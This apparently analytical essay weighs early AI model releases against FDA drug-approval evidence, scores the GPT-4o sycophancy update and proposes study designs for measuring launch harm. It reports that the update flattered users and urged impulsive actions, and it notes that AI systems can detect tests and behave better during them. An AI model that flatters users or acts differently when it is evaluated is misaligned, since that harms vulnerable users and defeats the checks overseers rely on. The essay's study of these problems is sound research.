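We can observe only the results of the release date a company chose. If it waits three months and fixes a fault, nobody can count the injuries the delay prevented, and if it launches at once, nobody learns what three more months of testing would have found. Drug regulators have the same problem. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, point out that a regulator gets little credit for rejecting a drug, since policymakers never observe the harm it would have done.

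Companies also choose which lessons to publish. Suppose a company learns 50 lessons about attackers and 50 about its own models' faults in a year, but publishes 45 of the first kind and only 10 of the second. Outsiders would think that more than four fifths of its lessons concerned attackers. Lawsuits and newspapers bias the evidence the other way, because they usually start from a disaster and so tend to miss the lessons that prevented one.

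Hindsight makes failures look easier to foresee than they were, and a warning is weak evidence unless we know how many similar warnings were false alarms. Suppose 5% of updates to a chatbot are bad, and expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones. If they also feel uneasy about half of the good ones, an update that worries them has only about an 8% chance of being bad. If they feel uneasy about just 5% of the good ones, the chance is about 46%. OpenAI's testers thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but OpenAI hasn't published how often they had felt that way about updates that turned out fine.

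### Scoring a single launch

A scoring method can show exactly where two people disagree, though it can't remove these problems. One possible method gives a failure 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five questions.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it new? | The company had seen it or had good reason to test for it | People knew of the problem, but not its form or frequency | Nobody had described it |
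| Did finding it take the public? | Staff or testers could find it | A few thousand invited users could find it | Only a public launch could reveal it |
| How fast was the fix? | More than a month, or never | Within a month, or only partial | Complete within a week |
| Did the company share the lesson? | No | In outline, or only with officials | In enough detail for a rival to check its own model |
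| Did the fix last? | The same failure returned within a year | A milder or related failure returned | Neither returned within a year |

The score is then

new × public × (fix + shared + lasting),

with a maximum of 2 × 2 × 6 = 24. The multiplication matters. If the company already knew of a failure, or its own testers could have found it, the launch scores nothing, however well the company behaved afterwards. Cost stays outside the formula, because there is no agreed number of lessons that makes up for one person in hospital.

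Here is how three people might score the sycophancy of GPT-4o:

| Question | Harsh | Middling | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Public | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fix | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lasting | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Score out of 24** | **0** | **4** | **12** |

The harsh scorer can point out that OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the launch, and the generous one can reply that nobody had measured how bad this update was. But neither could justify giving 2 points for newness, because Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The launch can therefore score at most 12.

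The evidence conflicts on whether it took a public release to find the failure. OpenAI's small A/B test had favoured the update, which suggests that more people were needed, but some testers had been uneasy about it, which suggests that they weren't. The middling score is based on the assumption that a few thousand volunteers, asked for written comments, would have complained about the flattery.

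OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the version it restored was also too flattering, so the fix was fast or partial depending on what one thinks needed fixing. OpenAI did share what it learned, explaining the causes in detail. Whether the fix lasted also depends on how one defines the problem. Sycophancy became less common with GPT-5 but didn't disappear, and replies that encourage emotional reliance later became more common. Anyone who says the fix lasted has to treat those replies as a separate problem.

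The harm from a release is the hardest part to measure. OpenAI acknowledged that a GPT‑4o update had validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the update had led one in a million of them to do something dangerous, that would be 500 people. Nobody has counted, and the figure could be far lower.

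Two people should score each launch separately and publish both results. To limit hindsight bias, they should judge newness using only documents from before the launch.

### What drug trials miss

In the United States, a company must test a new drug on patients and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, but serious problems often emerge later. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. After approval, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event, which meant a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) or a public safety notice. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the drug usually stayed on sale and the lesson was how to use it more safely.

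Trials miss these problems partly because they are small and short. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* notes that most of the trials behind approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. By the 3/p rule, a trial of 1,000 patients has a 95% chance of showing a side effect only if the effect occurs in at least one patient in about 333. A six-month trial can't show harm that takes a year to develop, no matter how common that harm is.

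FDA officials have gone further and argued that reviewers couldn't have foreseen most of these problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs and found that those with larger trials were no less likely to get a later boxed warning or be withdrawn. They concluded that such problems may be unavoidable with the data reviewers have. That supports the first premise, though the FDA did the reviews and so has an interest in this conclusion.

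The number of users also seems to affect how quickly safety problems are found. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) looked at 560 drugs, 23% of which had a later safety action. Among the more recent approvals, drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to have their first safety action. This is probably because problems are hard to detect when few patients take a drug, as AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports.

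But drugs took about a third as long to reach their first safety action when the FDA had required follow-up studies at approval. The FDA may order such studies for drugs it already suspects, so the studies may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits what happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users before anybody counted how many were in crisis. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said that researchers might find problems sooner by linking medical records, insurance claims and later trials. He also said his study couldn't show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of problems.

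Medicine's closest equivalent to early release is accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious illness on preliminary evidence, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer life. Downing and colleagues found that these drugs had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of others. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), using a broader definition that included ordinary label warnings. The FDA accepts this risk because people with few other treatments may die while waiting for better evidence, a reason that rarely applies to users of a chatbot launched three months early.

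### Does haste add harm?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees for reviewing their products. In return the agency accepted deadlines, now six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. Approvals began to bunch just before the deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

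The FDA found mistakes in the data. After Carpenter corrected them, the figures were 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. He admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many too, and he put his raw data online. The percentages correspond to only about 13 deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few errors could change them a lot.

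Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the link again over a longer period. They suspected that reviewers facing a deadline cut short the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the study still contained clear errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting these problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Schick and Nardinelli were also among the FDA officials who found no deadline effect in the 219 drugs.

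Two studies by other teams make me doubt that the effect is only a data error. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved near a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the usual rate. Cohen and colleagues studied a different deadline, the end of the year. Almost 19% of approvals in their US, European and Asian sample came in December, though no rule required it. In the American and European data, the December drugs had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than similar drugs.

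Cohen and colleagues tested whether the December drugs were riskier to begin with. They looked at American drugs whose applications were due for a decision in December and found no more reports for those drugs than for others. Only the drugs that regulators actually approved in December had excess reports, which points to the hurried review.

Cohen and colleagues then roughly estimated the damage. American and European regulators approved about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug had about 1,200 reports, so 20% more means roughly 18,500 extra reports a year. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives around 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. But a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death, and Cohen and colleagues couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner.

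Speed by itself looks less dangerous than rushing to meet a deadline. In Downing's data, drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as others. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) reports that the FDA's breakthrough programme, which gives companies early advice from senior officials, cut late-stage development time by 23%, and that the drugs were as safe after approval as similar ones. But Doernberg and colleagues found that breakthrough drugs reached their first safety action much sooner than others. Those drugs may have been more dangerous, more closely monitored or both.

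The drug evidence supports OpenAI's claim that faster testing isn't necessarily worse. It is less reassuring about a company moving a launch forward by several months because of rumours about a rival.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers can follow a drug for a decade because it stays the same after approval, but a chatbot may change every few weeks. At the median pace in Downing's study, a chatbot's maker would have replaced it several times before anyone learned the first serious lesson about it. The maker can also repair a chatbot overnight, which makes early release less risky than selling an unfinished drug.

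Other differences from drugs make AI harder to test. An AI system can recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Once it is released, thousands of people try new ways to make it misbehave and post the most effective ones online. It can also be used against strangers, whereas drugs mostly harm the patients who take them, so adverse-event reports from users would miss some of the worst cases.

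The deadlines also differ. Congress and the FDA set deadlines for drug reviewers, who started after the company had finished its trials. An AI company sets its own release date, does most of its own testing and can drop tests to meet the date, so rushing could do more damage than it does in medicine. Drug approval also provides no evidence on whether lessons from weak AI systems apply to stronger ones, because a new heart drug isn't a more powerful version of the previous one.

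### Studies that would help

Before a launch, the company, outside testers and independent forecasters could separately list the failures they expect, give each failure a probability, and file the lists with a third party. After six months, judges would compare the lists with what happened. OpenAI has already registered forecasts for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, but these lists would also cover new kinds of misbehaviour and harm to users.

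People could cheat by listing every conceivable disaster. A scoring rule prevents that by charging each forecast

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 60% to a failure that never occurs pays 0.36, while someone who gave it 5% pays 0.0025. If serious failures kept appearing that nobody had listed, the first premise would gain real support. The lists would also preserve the warnings that came to nothing, which we need in order to judge the ones that came true.

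To measure how much more a company learns from a wider release, it could release a model to 10,000 randomly chosen users, then 100,000, then a million, and record each serious failure when it first appears. If the first step revealed twelve failures, the second four more and the third only one more, the company could ask whether finding the last one justified exposing another 900,000 people to the model. Choosing users at random matters because volunteers tend to know more about chatbots than the public does.

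Time also passes at each step, so the company should keep studying the first 10,000 users throughout. If a failure that appeared at a million users soon turns up among the original 10,000 too, the company could have found it by waiting, without adding users. Companies could run an easier version of this test today by drawing random samples of 10,000 users from the logs of past launches and checking which known failures appear in them. That would miss failures that depend on having many users, such as a jailbreak that spreads from user to user.

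Releasing a model in random steps would also allow a fair measurement of harm, since some people would have the new model while similar people still had the old one. OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of its weekly users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.18%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 290,000 users in each group. ChatGPT has many times more users than that. The company would still have to help anyone it found in danger in either group.

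Outsiders would learn most about haste from launch records showing who gave warnings, which tests were unfinished and when the company chose the date. Researchers could then adapt Cohen's method by comparing launches that a company brought forward because of a rival with launches that kept their planned dates. A rival's announcement has little to do with whether a model is ready, so a higher failure rate among the hurried launches would be good evidence that haste does harm. But if the true failure rates were 15% and 5%, as in Carpenter's corrected figures, the study would need about 140 launches in each group. No company has that many major launches, so researchers would have to include small updates and pool several companies' records. The raw data should be open to critics, as Carpenter's was, because open data helped both sides find errors in the drug studies.

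Comparing firms that delayed with firms that didn't is the weakest of these designs, because there are few firms and they differ in many ways. The comparison can also mislead if the products differed in risk from the start, as happens in medicine. Schick, Miller and colleagues found that priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to get a later boxed warning, but Mezher (2017) explains in *FDA Officials* that doctors accept more risk in drugs for serious illnesses. A careful AI company will likewise delay the models that worry it most, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and those models may cause more trouble even if the delay was useful. A fair comparison would have to match models that looked equally dangerous in testing, where one company delayed release and another didn't.
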